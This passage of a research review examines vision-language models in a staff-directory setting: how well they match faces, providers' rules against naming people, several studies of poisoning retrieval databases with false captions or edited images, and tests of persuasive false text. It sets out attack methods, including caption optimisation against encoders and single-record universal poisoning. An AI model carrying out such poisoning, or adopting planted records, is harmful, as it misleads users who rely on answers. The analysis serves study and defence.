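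Familiar faces are easier for models to compare. Shahgir and colleagues showed models a reference face and four candidates, and asked which candidate was the same person, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The known faces belonged to East Asian male celebrities whom the model had named correctly at least once, and the unknown faces were computer-generated. They made every test picture with the same image generator so that differences in image quality would not reveal the answer.

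| Model | Known faces | Unknown faces | Unknown faces, from internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% | 74.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.8% | 32.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 50.4% | 36.5% | 42.1% |

For the last column, the researchers ignored the model's answer and picked the candidate whose internal representation was most similar to that of the reference face. This method did better than the model's answer in every case, so the models had visual information that they failed to use. The gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the researchers reported its score from whichever layer did best.

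One explanation is that models compare images through words. A model that recognises Jackie Chan in both pictures can match the two names without comparing eyes and noses. When the face is a stranger's, the model has no name to match, so it relies on vague or invented descriptions.

Internal representations of known faces were also easier to match, at 97.2% for Qwen3VL-2B, so some of the advantage may come from better visual representations of faces that were common in training. To test the role of names, Shahgir and colleagues taught the same model names such as "brick" and "anchor" for random scribbles. Its accuracy at matching the scribbles rose from 29% to 86%. This is good evidence that names help, although the training also showed the model many pictures of each scribble and made its internal representations of them easier to match.

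Training can at least partly fix this weakness. Training Qwen3VL-2B to compare scribbles directly, without names, raised its score on unknown faces from 41.1% to 60.4%. Without such training, models are likely to be worst at checking pictures of ordinary employees and private citizens, the people most office records describe.

### Names from text and tools

A model can also name someone without recognising the face. In July 2025 the blog minimaxir gave six models a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film. Llama 4 Scout answered that the image did not contain enough information to identify anyone, then offered likely names based on the film's title, mostly from the cast of an earlier film. Mistral Small 3.2 gave five names for the four actors, all wrong. It also misidentified Priscilla Chan, in a photo with her husband, Mark Zuckerberg, as Sheryl Sandberg, a former colleague of his who often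 appears in pictures with him but does not look like Chan.

These are single examples from an informal test, but they show how a plausible context can produce a wrong name. Even a correct name may not come from the face. Gemini 2.5 Flash named all four actors on the poster in the correct order, but the studio had announced the cast a year earlier. The model may have taken the names from news articles and only needed to match them to positions on the poster.

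Metadata, the hidden information stored in an image file, does not always reach the model. Claude, for example, does not receive it, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers. A name in a photo's metadata reaches Claude only if other software copies it into the prompt. An attacker who changed the metadata would therefore affect some systems and not others.

A model's own skill with faces matters less when a tool supplies the information. Narayan and colleagues ran specialist programs on face images and gave the results to three models as text, along with the questions. Scores rose by 13 to 30 percentage points on recognising expressions, by 7 to 12 on judging the angle of the head, and by 4 to 7 on labelling parts of the face. The experiment involved no names, and the researchers didn't test how the models respond when a specialist program is wrong. But a model that relies on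 a tool because it analyses faces poorly is also less able to detect the tool's mistakes.

### What providers say about naming people

Some companies train their models not to name people in photos, even if the models have learned to recognize them. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the company's first widely available model with vision, describes tests with photos of celebrities, politicians and OpenAI employees. After training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy on them fell to 0%. It also refused requests to say whether two photos show the same person, which is the comparison the reception desk would need.

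OpenAI appears to have at least partly lifted that second restriction for its next model, since GPT-4o scored 78% on FaceXBench's questions about matching high-resolution faces. A model that consistently refused those questions would have scored close to zero.

Anthropic controlled how Claude identified people in images partly through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) quotes the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which told the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind". Claude could discuss a person the user had identified in the picture, but was never to confirm that the name matched the face. A fuller version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, also covers celebrities and politicians, and forbids Claude to mention a person's job or achievements if it could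 know them only by recognising the face.

Those prompts applied to Anthropic's own apps, not to software that other developers built on Claude. But minimaxir's test used the developer interface, and Claude Sonnet 4 still declined to name Barack Obama, which suggests that Anthropic had also trained the behaviour into the model. GPT-4.1 also declined, while the other four models named him. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes only part of its current prompts, so reading them would not settle what Claude does now.

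Anthropic's current developer guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states more clearly that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". AWS's *Image understanding limitations* gives a similar rule for Amazon's Nova models, which do not identify or name people in images, documents or videos. Neither company's statement mentions comparing two photos or checking a name that the user has supplied. A developer who wants to rely on such a check would have to test whether the model will do it.

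### What refusal means for checking

A model that will not compare a face with a name cannot report a mismatch. Suppose the linked record labels a well-known politician's photo as "Tom Hale, network engineer." A model following Anthropic's 2024 instructions would use the record's name and discuss Hale without mentioning the politician. Although it would not have confirmed the name, a user who reads a fluent answer about Hale next to the photo may well assume that the model checked it.

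A model's refusal to identify people from their faces makes no difference when the record holds only an unknown person's name, because no model could check that name against a face. The model can still point out a missing beard, since describing a face does not require identifying anyone. The refusal does prevent a check when the model could recognise a famous face, or when the record includes a stored picture and the developer has ruled out comparing it with the face.

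It is unclear how large that drawback is. Hintersdorf and colleagues, Narayan and colleagues, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, and Shahgir and colleagues all measured whether models could name or match faces, but none of them gave a model a face it recognised together with a false name. Even a model that identifies faces when asked might accept the false name without volunteering a correction. Shahgir and colleagues' lists of the celebrities each model can name would be a useful starting point for testing this.

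### The case for refusing

The privacy argument is strong because a model that names people would let anyone with a phone identify a stranger in the street. CLIP's results show that models can also learn to name people who aren't famous. Models trained on web images could learn a name from a few dozen captioned photos, and sometimes from just one, without the consent of the people in them. Hintersdorf and colleagues regard this as a serious privacy risk, but they also see a benefit in their test, which people could use to find out whether a company had trained on their photos and then ask for deletion.

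Privacy is also a reason to refuse to confirm names. A rule against naming strangers would achieve little if the model still accepted or rejected each name a user suggested, because the user could work through a list. The CLIP test in effect automates this with 1,000 names.

Refusal also prevents wrong names. InternVL3.5-14B usually gave a wrong name even for very famous men, and an error about a private person could do much more damage, as mistaken arrests in the United States show. OpenAI cited the risk of bias as well as privacy, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that accuracy varied across groups, which supports the concern about bias.

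Some of the strongest objections to withholding names come from blind people. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, a service that describes the world to blind and low-vision users. Its testers repeatedly asked for information about the faces of people they met. OpenAI decided to allow descriptions of faces without names, and said it hoped to find a way to let these users identify people too. Unchecked records are also a greater risk for blind users. A blind receptionist, for example, can't compare a visitor with the stored picture and has to rely on the system.

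OpenAI also left open whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing. An exception for public figures would help expose false captions on photos of politicians, where the public interest is high and the expectation of privacy is low. But it is hard to decide who counts as a public figure, since the fact that a model has learned a face from 30 photos does not show whether the person sought publicity.

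The office can avoid most of the conflict. A vision-language model receives much the same input whether a receptionist is checking a colleague or a stalker is checking a stranger, so it has little basis for treating the two cases differently. But the office knows whose pictures it holds and whether those people consented. It can compare the faces with a dedicated matcher, which would also be more accurate, and give the vision-language model only the result. The model's answer then depends on that result and on the record being genuine.

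## False text and images placed in the database

An attacker who changes the job title in Adeyemi's record is altering one that the software already fetches whenever she walks in. In other databases, existing records are harder to change, but new ones are easy to add. An online shop may collect listings from thousands of sellers, and a news archive may take captions from volunteers. An outsider can add a record to such a collection, but the software may fetch other records instead.

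A false record therefore has to pass two gates. The software has to fetch it, and the model has to adopt its content in the answer. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and *PoisonedEye*, which describes an attack with a single injected record, builds that record around the same two requirements. The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(fetched) × P(adopted, if fetched)

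If the software fetches a false record for 60% of questions and the model adopts it in 70% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 42% of questions.

A false record must first be retrieved, and whether false text helps depends on how the software searches. RAP searches by picture alone, so false text does not affect its ranking, but false text can move a record up the list in Das and colleagues' design.

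### A false caption under a true picture

In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) study an attacker who can write the text attached to an image but can't change the image. Their attack, MM-MEPA, could target a shop that controls its product photos but lets sellers write the descriptions. The attacker knows the target question and its correct answer, but not which encoder or model the system uses.

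In these systems the user types a question instead of showing a photo, and the software compares the question's embedding with those of the pictures and captions. Each record gets a score that mixes two cosine similarities:

score = α × cos(question, image) + (1 − α) × cos(question, text)

The designer sets α, a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker cannot change the image term, which leaves the text term. A caption that simply repeated the question would score very well, but it would fit the picture badly, and a system that compares captions with their pictures might reject it. So the attacker solves a constrained problem:

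maximise cos(question, text), subject to cos(image, text) ≥ τ

Here τ is the lowest similarity between picture and caption that the attacker allows.

Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. The points whose similarity to the image is at least τ form a round cap centred on the image, and the attacker wants the point in that cap nearest to the question. When τ is 0.2, the edge of the cap is 78° from its centre, so a caption can be far from the image and still fall inside the cap. Not every point corresponds to a real sentence, so the attacker has a language model write a batch of captions that state the false answer, discards those outside the cap and keeps the one closest to the question.

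Suppose someone asks a staff directory what colour Ruth Adeyemi's lanyard is, and her photo shows a blue one. The photo's similarity to the question is 0.30, α is 0.5 and τ is 0.2.

| Caption | Similarity to question | Similarity to image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "Ruth Adeyemi, payroll" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| False: "What colour is Ruth Adeyemi's lanyard? Red" | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| False: "Ruth Adeyemi at her desk, wearing a red lanyard" | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
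| False: "Office worker with a red lanyard" | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The attacker discards the caption that repeats the question, because 0.15 is below τ, and picks the one about the desk. If the attacker adds it as a second record with the same photo, the image term is 0.15 for both records, so the ranking depends only on the captions. The false caption ranks first, with 0.55 against 0.45. People usually write captions to describe a picture, not to answer a particular question about it, so a caption written for the question has an advantage.

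### What MM-MEPA achieved

Edemacu and Shokri tested the attack on 230 questions from MMQA and 2,511 from WebQA, two public collections of questions that draw on pictures and their captions. They added one false caption per question. The software used one of four encoders to fetch the best-matching record for each MMQA question and the best two for each WebQA question, then passed them to a model, either BLIP-2 or LLaVA.

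| Questions and encoder | True record fetched, before attack | False caption fetched | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 59.6% → 41.3% |
| MMQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 59.1% → 38.7% |
| MMQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 47.8% → 34.3% |
| MMQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 37.8% → 11.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 38.3% → 7.9% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 39.4% → 6.3% |
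| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 39.1% → 7.9% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 34.0% → 29.5% |

The first row allows a rough estimate for the second gate. The software fetched a false caption for 40.4% of questions. If those questions were typical, LLaVA would have answered 59.6% of them correctly without the attack, which is about 24% of all questions. Accuracy fell by 18 points, so LLaVA lost about three quarters of the correct answers it would otherwise have given to those questions.

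The attack did more damage on WebQA, mostly after retrieval, when LLaVA answered the questions. With CLIP, the software still fetched a true record for 52.8% of questions after the attack, down from 66.1%. That drop is much too small to explain the fall in accuracy from 38.3% to 7.9%. For at least 42% of questions, LLaVA received both a true record and the false caption, and the true record did little to prevent wrong answers.

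The paper's headline success rate of 91.6% comes from SigLIP and BLIP-2 on MMQA. SigLIP found the right record for only 15% of those questions before any attack, so the false caption had little competition. A retrieval system that inaccurate is barely usable, and the attack's success against it is weak evidence about how a working system would fare. On WebQA, SigLIP was the hardest encoder to attack.

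The paper's measure of success is also flawed, because it counts any answer that appears word for word in the false caption, even if the software did not fetch that caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MMQA, the success rate was 50.0%, but the software fetched the false caption for only 40.4% of questions. Some of the successes must have been wrong answers that happened to match text in a caption the model was never given. The loss in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm.

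BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023, so the figures may not carry over to current models. The retrieval results are less affected by the models' age because they depend on the encoders, and CLIP is still common.

The attacker needs to anticipate the question but not its exact wording. When Edemacu and Shokri had a language model rephrase every question without changing the false captions, the attack's success rate for CLIP and LLaVA on MMQA fell only from 40.1% to 37.6%. A rephrased question has an embedding similar to the original's, so the false caption's embedding is still close to the question's.

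### Why the similarity check failed

One defence is to reject records whose picture and caption have a low similarity score, but a cut-off high enough to remove most false captions would also remove most true ones. Edemacu and Shokri found that the scores for true and false captions overlapped almost completely with all four encoders and both sets of questions.

This is partly because the attacker has already thrown out captions with a low score. But the check would work poorly even against a careless attacker, because cosine similarity mainly measures whether a picture and a text are about the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the singer P. Susheela's earrings, and the false caption says they are studs. "Stud earrings" and "hoop earrings" describe nearly the same scene, and the images would differ in only a few pixels. In the directory example, the true caption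 scores 0.30 against the photo and the false one 0.28. The caption about an office worker scores 0.32, higher than the true one, even though it also gives the wrong colour.

A true caption may also mention things that the picture doesn't show. An encoder can't match "Ruth Adeyemi, payroll" to anything in a stranger's face, so a false caption that names several visible objects may fit the picture better. Edemacu and Shokri suggest comparing captions with particular regions of the picture instead of the whole picture.

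In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also placed false text beside the original image. The software fetched it 43% of the time, close to the rate for MM-MEPA with CLIP, but the attack produced the false answer only 4.8% of the time. The difference from MM-MEPA's results may come from the captions, which Edemacu and Shokri chose to suit both the picture and the question, or from their generous measure of success. They measured real losses in accuracy, but a model that stops giving the right answer has not necessarily given the attacker's. A false caption clearly can do harm when the picture contradicts it, but how often it produces the attacker's chosen answer is unsettled.

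### False text with a picture to match

The main attacks in *MM-POISONRAG* change the picture as well as the text. In the local attack, the attacker targets one question, writes a false caption and uses an image generator to produce a matching picture. An attacker who can run the system's encoder can also adjust the picture's pixels to bring its embedding closer to that of the question. Ha and colleagues report success rates of up to 56%.

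A check that compared captions with their pictures caught none of these records. If someone adds a generated picture of a woman in a red lanyard and captions it "Ruth Adeyemi wearing a red lanyard", the caption matches the picture. The new record contradicts Adeyemi's true record, but a defender could detect that only by comparing the two.

The global attack uses a single record to spoil the answers to every question. The attacker optimises a picture to have the highest possible average similarity to a large set of questions, so that the software retrieves it whatever the user asks. This can work because even a genuine picture and its caption are only modestly similar, and a picture optimised directly for similarity can score higher than all the genuine ones. With one such record, accuracy fell to 0%. The attacker needs access to the encoder, and the strongest version also requires access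 to the answering model. Users would quickly notice that every answer is nonsense, whereas a wrong answer to one question could go unnoticed for months.

*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) found a similar limit in databases that store screenshots of documents. An attacker with inside access to the models could use one malicious image to disrupt the answers to any question, but this universal attack failed without that access.

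*Poisoned-MRAG* studies systems in which the user supplies a picture with the question. An attacker who has the same picture can easily get a false record retrieved by storing that picture with false text. A picture's similarity to itself is 1, so no other record can rank higher. With five such pairs per question in a database of 481,782 pairs, the attack succeeded on 49 of the 50 questions tested (98%), using models from about 2024.

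The attacker rarely has the user's exact picture, though this is plausible for a press photo or product shot that many people copy from the same web page. A reception camera takes a new photo each time, but another photo of the same person would still be a fairly close match. Storing one picture five times also makes the attack easier to detect, and the success rate dropped when the researchers removed duplicates from the database.

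*Poisoned-MRAG* also tests a version that is harder to notice. The attacker starts with a picture that fits the false text and changes its pixels slightly, so that its embedding is similar to that of the user's picture. A person who inspects the record sees a picture that matches the text. The attacker needs an encoder to calculate the change, and that change may not work on a different one.

### One edited picture and no control of the text

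Many systems write their own captions, and some never show captions to the answering model, so false text does not work against them. In *Vis-Poison* (August 2026), Liang, Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who can add one picture to the database but cannot control any text.

The attacker takes a genuine picture that answers the question and has an image-editing model change only the relevant detail, such as the foot for the question "How many toes does a rooster have?" The rest of the picture stays the same, which helps the attack both when the software retrieves pictures and when the model answers. An automatic caption will probably mention a rooster in a yard and not its toes, so the software still retrieves the picture for questions about roosters. The model then examines the altered foot to answer the question.

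Liang and colleagues made 4,416 edited pictures that passed an automatic check, 73% of those they attempted, and tested 1,260 of them. They added each to collections of up to 30,000 everyday photos. Some of the systems searched captions written by one of nine models, and others used one of three encoders to compare the question directly with the pictures. All of them passed only the top picture to the answering model. The researchers tested six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

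The paper measures retrieval and answering separately. When CLIP searched 30,000 photos from the COCO collection, it retrieved the edited picture for 66.75% of questions. Given that picture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 69.5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 46.4%, which nearly matches the lowest success rate measured for Claude with this kind of search, 46.35%. Success at one step therefore hardly affected the chance of success at the other. Across all models and search methods, between 40% and 65% of attacks on the largest collections succeeded.

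The models differed little at the second gate, ranging from 68.1% for Qwen3.5 to 73.1% for Kimi-K2.6. The kind of edit mattered much more. Colour changes succeeded 86.9% of the time and object replacements 83.0%, while changes to the number of objects succeeded 58.0% of the time and layout changes 53.9%. Models are weaker at counting and judging positions, which may sometimes have kept them from reading the false evidence correctly.

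Edited pictures often misled models even on questions they could already answer. Liang and colleagues first asked the models each question without a picture. When a model had answered correctly, the edited picture still led it to the false answer 62.4% of the time on average. Designers build these systems to answer from the evidence they retrieve, and that evidence can include an edited picture, such as one of a five-toed rooster. A model that always preferred its stored knowledge would be useless for a staff directory, where it has to rely on the retrieved records.

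Getting the edited picture retrieved was probably easier in this test than it would be in practice. The picture competed with everyday photos of other things, and as the paper describes the test, the unedited original was not among them. A real collection with a picture of a rooster's foot would offer more competition. CLIP also fetched the edited picture less often as the collection grew, from 88.65% of the time with 1,000 photos to 74.60% with 10,000 and 66.75% with 30,000, and many real databases are far larger. Fetching three pictures instead of one reduced the share of false answers from 70.6% to 63.1%, but the two extra pictures were unrelated photos, so the test doesn't show what a model does when the true picture is beside the false one.

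Filters caught few of the edits. A forgery detector flagged 3.89% of 180 sampled pictures, and fact-checking the automatic captions stopped 22.78%. The other captions passed because they were accurate, though incomplete. The same fact-checking filter blocked every attempt in the style of *PoisonedEye*, which relies on instructions hidden in the text.

Liang and colleagues did not give the model any text that contradicted the image. If Adeyemi's record said that payroll staff wear blue lanyards, a photo edited to show a red one would contradict the record, and the model might be able to detect the mismatch.

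### Altering the photo instead of the database

An attacker who can't write to the database can still try to make the software return the wrong record by altering the photo it looks up. Researchers have studied this in multimodal entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a picture or text to the right entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. A linker might have to decide whether a photo captioned "Jordan" shows the basketball player, the actor or the country. The software at the reception desk makes the same kind of decision, and an error produces a false link.

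Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Foundation Models for Multimodal Entity Linking*, made small pixel changes to photos from five datasets. They assumed an attacker with full access to the matcher, who can calculate which change to each pixel will most increase the matcher's error. In the milder of their two settings, one standard method could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. They tested the matchers with the photo alone, and then with a true text description added. The results below are for Wikidata-MEL, a dataset made up mostly of people.

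| Matcher | Photo only, before → after | Photo and text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.1% → 31.4% | 66.1% → 42.8% |
| FLAVA | 50.7% → 27.0% | 64.0% → 52.5% |
| BLIP | 45.4% → 44.5% | 67.3% → 45.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text partly protects against altered photos. Accuracy after the attack was higher with text for all three models, but for CLIP and BLIP that is because it started higher. CLIP lost 23 points with text and 19 without, and BLIP lost 22 with text and 1 without. Only FLAVA lost less with text. Under another attack method, BLIP scored 31.4% with text and 43.3% without, so adding the true description lowered its accuracy.

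The study also tested three vision-language models, with mixed results. When Qwen2.5-VL was given just the photo, the mild attack reduced its accuracy only from 70.1% to 68.4% on the Richpedia-MEL dataset. On Wikidata-MEL, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 49.5%, but that figure is doubtful because the published photo-only results for all three models match almost digit for digit between Wikidata-MEL and WIKIPerson, a different dataset of people. One set was probably copied over the other by mistake.

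Wang and colleagues' remedy fetches descriptions of the candidates from the web. It raised CLIP's accuracy on the altered Wikidata-MEL photos from 31.4% to 43.8%, but it also gives more influence to text that strangers can edit, which is the weakness that MM-MEPA exploits.

### Access, success and realism

| Attack | Access needed | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption, true picture (Edemacu and Shokri) | Can write captions; knows the question and its answer | With CLIP and LLaVA on MMQA, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3% | High for sites with open text fields; models from 2023 |
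| False caption and picture, one question (Ha and colleagues) | Can add a record; knows the question; access to the encoder helps | Up to 56% | Fairly high where anyone can upload |
| One record against all questions (Ha and colleagues) | Can add a record; has the encoder and, for the strongest version, the model | Accuracy fell to 0% | Low, as users would soon notice |
| User's own picture with false text (*Poisoned-MRAG*) | Can add five records; has the user's picture | Up to 98% | Limited to pictures the attacker can obtain |
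| One edited picture (Liang and colleagues) | Can publish one picture; knows the question | 40% to 65% | High for databases that collect images from the web; true picture apparently absent |
| Altered photo, untouched database (Wang and colleagues) | Can alter the photo; has full access to the matcher | CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 31.4% on Wikidata-MEL | Higher for public encoders such as CLIP than for private ones |

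The attacks can't be ranked by their success rates, because some rates measure how often the model gives a false answer and others measure how often it loses a correct one, and the databases and models differ. The highest rate, 98%, is for an attacker who already has the user's picture.

Most of these attackers are also assumed to know what the user will ask. Yang, Zheng and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It is unrealistic for a general search tool, where an attacker would have to guess among millions of possible questions, but much less so for a system with a narrow purpose. For example, anyone can predict that a receptionist will ask who the visitor is and what they do.

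## Whether a model follows the image or the text

A false record does harm only if the model answers from it. When the record contradicts the photo, the model can give the record's answer, the photo's answer or some other answer, or it can report the conflict. The text-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the answer that the text supports, and the image-following rate is the share in which it gives the answer that the image supports. Published text-following rates range from about 1% to almost 90%. A high rate is not a fault in itself, because the text is often the better source.

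### What a sound judge would do

Suppose a visitor's lanyard looks red in the photo, but the record lists it as blue. In past checks, the model read colours from photos correctly 95% of the time, and the records were right 99% of the time. Assume that all colours are equally common, that the model's errors are independent of errors in the records, and that an error is equally likely to produce any of the other colours.

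If the lanyard is blue, the record is right and the photo reading is wrong. If it is red, the reverse is true. The odds are therefore:

blue : red = (0.99 × 0.05) : (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0495 : 0.0095

The probability that the record is right is 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.0095), or about 84%. The small chance that both sources are wrong lowers this by less than a percentage point, so a judge who has to name one colour should say blue.

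If tampering cuts the records' accuracy to 60%, the odds that the record is right become (0.60 × 0.05) : (0.95 × 0.40), or 0.03 : 0.38, which is a probability of about 7%. The judge should now say red. The two sources are equally credible when the records, like the photo readings, are right 95% of the time. Following the text is therefore justified when the records are more accurate than that, and an attack makes this assumption false.

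The judge also needs evidence of how accurate the particular record is, such as who last edited it. An attacker who alters one record in 10,000 barely changes the database's average accuracy, but every answer drawn from that record will be wrong. A judge who knows only the average will follow the false record, even though their reasoning is correct.

For quantities such as height, a judge can combine the sources instead of choosing one. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers with a standard formula that weights each source by how little its estimates vary:

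weight of text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

Here σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely the estimates spread. Suppose the record gives a visitor's height as 170 cm, with a typical error of 2 cm, and the model estimates 180 cm from the photo, with a typical error of 6 cm. The text gets a weight of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/36) = 0.9, and the combined estimate is 171 cm. This works well when both sources describe the same person with small errors. If the software has linked the photo to somebody else's record, the combined estimate mixes two people's heights and may match neither.

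### "Blind faith in text"

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models tend to follow text over images. The study tested ten models on 5,500 questions in four tasks: everyday photos, documents, maths problems with pictures, and identifying the brand behind a web page. For each question, a model saw the image with text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong answer, or was irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

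They counted only questions on which the model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. The table shows how often selected models then followed false text, as a share of the answers that matched either source.

| Model | Photos | Documents | Maths | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
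| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

Models differ in how much they follow false text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photo questions fell from 79% without any added text to 29% with false text. GPT-4o's fell from 78% to 71%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 67% to 68%.

The ratios in the table leave out answers that match neither the image nor the text, so they can understate how much false text lowers accuracy. By this measure, Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text on photo questions 29% of the time, but its accuracy dropped from 86% to 51%. If every answer had matched either the image or the text, its accuracy would have been about 60%.

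Of the four tasks, the brand task is the closest to matching a face with a name. The model receives a screenshot of a web page and the page's code. Phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, can put a false brand name in the code to mislead software that checks it. Qwen2-VL-7B and most of the commercial models lost little accuracy when the code was misleading, perhaps because a logo is easy to read. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%.

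Some models were also poor at telling true text from false. On photo questions, Claude Haiku followed the text 87% of the time when it was true and 83% when it was false. Qwen2-VL-7B followed true text 13% of the time and false text 29%. Both models were given the image, so they could in principle have done much better.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes from training. Developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text, so text-only examples far outnumber examples with images. If there are N text-only examples and M with images, the researchers' upper limit on the model's error on image tasks includes this term:

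N / (N + M) × ε

Here ε is an error that arises from training one model on both kinds of data. For text-only tasks the term is M / (N + M) × ε. With nine text examples for every example with an image, the term is 0.9ε for image tasks and 0.1ε for text-only tasks. But these are upper limits on the error, and a higher limit does not prove a larger error. The argument also does not explain why models that all learned mostly from text differ so much.

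Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 extra examples, which included true, false and irrelevant texts, raised its accuracy with false text from 29% to 71%. Its accuracy with true text fell from 92% to 88% because it no longer used some of the helpful text. A larger language model helped less, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT still followed false text on photo questions 68% of the time.

### When the image wins

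In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found many cases in which models followed the image rather than the text. They built five datasets with 1,729 mismatched pairs: networks with tables of their connections, plots of curves with formulas, plots of polynomials with equations, science questions, and photos with descriptions. They altered the text by fixed rules or by hand so that it led to a different answer from the image. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B.

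Pezeshkpour and colleagues measure which input a model follows by subtracting the percentage of answers that follow the text from the percentage that follow the image. In the published version, they report values from +56.8, strongly favouring the image, to −85.1, strongly favouring the text, depending on the task and model.

Task difficulty strongly affected whether models followed the image or the text. When asked for the roots of a polynomial (the values at which it equals zero), models mostly followed the text for the simplest equations but shifted toward the image for degree two and above. The plots marked the roots in red, so the roots stayed fairly easy to read from the image while the equations became harder to solve. On networks with 32 or more connections, most models answered only from the image. The shift was less clear on the science questions, because models often got the hard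 ones wrong even when the image and text agreed.

The researchers also showed models the mismatched pairs and asked which source would be easier to use. The stronger models usually named the source they had relied on, which suggests that a model tends to follow whichever source is easier. In a staff directory that is nearly always the record, since a model can read "grey hair" in the text but has to judge hair colour from a poorly lit photo.

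Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried three ways of prompting models to notice mismatches:

- telling the model to answer "Mismatch" if the image and text disagree
- telling it to work through the image, then the text, and then compare the two
- running it once on the image and once on the text, and a third time to compare the two answers

Half the pairs in this test matched, so guessing would score 50%. No method was best on every dataset. For GPT-4o, separate runs worked best on networks, at 81%, against 68% for the simple instruction. On photos with descriptions, the simple instruction did better, at 76% against 69% for separate runs. Qwen2-VL-72B scored between 49% and 55% on the three mathematical datasets with every method. Separate runs help only if the model can answer from each source alone, because a misread image produces a false mismatch or hides a real one.

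### Persuasive false text

An attacker who writes a database record can also include text arguing that it is correct. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much the style of a false text affects models' answers in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* From 2,000 questions about everyday photos, they kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly, so every model started at 100% accuracy. For each question, they chose the wrong option that the models had found most plausible and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write texts arguing for it.

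The messages came in four styles: insisting on the wrong answer without giving reasons, arguing from supposed visual details (for instance, that a flying bird must be sitting because the picture shows no motion blur), claiming expertise in image processing, and using emotional language. The table shows accuracy after a single message.

| Model | Insistence | Argument | Expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
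| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |

Average accuracy across all 11 models and four styles was 51.7%. Since every model could answer every question from the photo, the false text caused almost all of the loss. Later messages lowered accuracy less than the first did. After four messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 79% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o mini answered 12% correctly.

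Answering image questions accurately did not guarantee that a model would resist false arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% on the original 2,000 questions, slightly higher than GPT-4o, but false arguments led it to abandon far more of its correct answers. This may be because the researchers switched off the extended reasoning that some models do before answering, which might have helped those models resist.

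A line in the system prompt telling the model to check its answer against the image raised average accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points for the four commercial models. GPT-4o mini gained 16 points against insistence but still gave the wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

### Conflicts in retrieved records

In those tests, somebody gives the model the false text directly, whereas a retrieval system fetches text as evidence. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduced CMC-Bench, a test for this setting with 3,768 cases based on questions about charts and university subjects. The cases cover four types of conflict: facts, dates, entities (such as people or companies) and level of detail.

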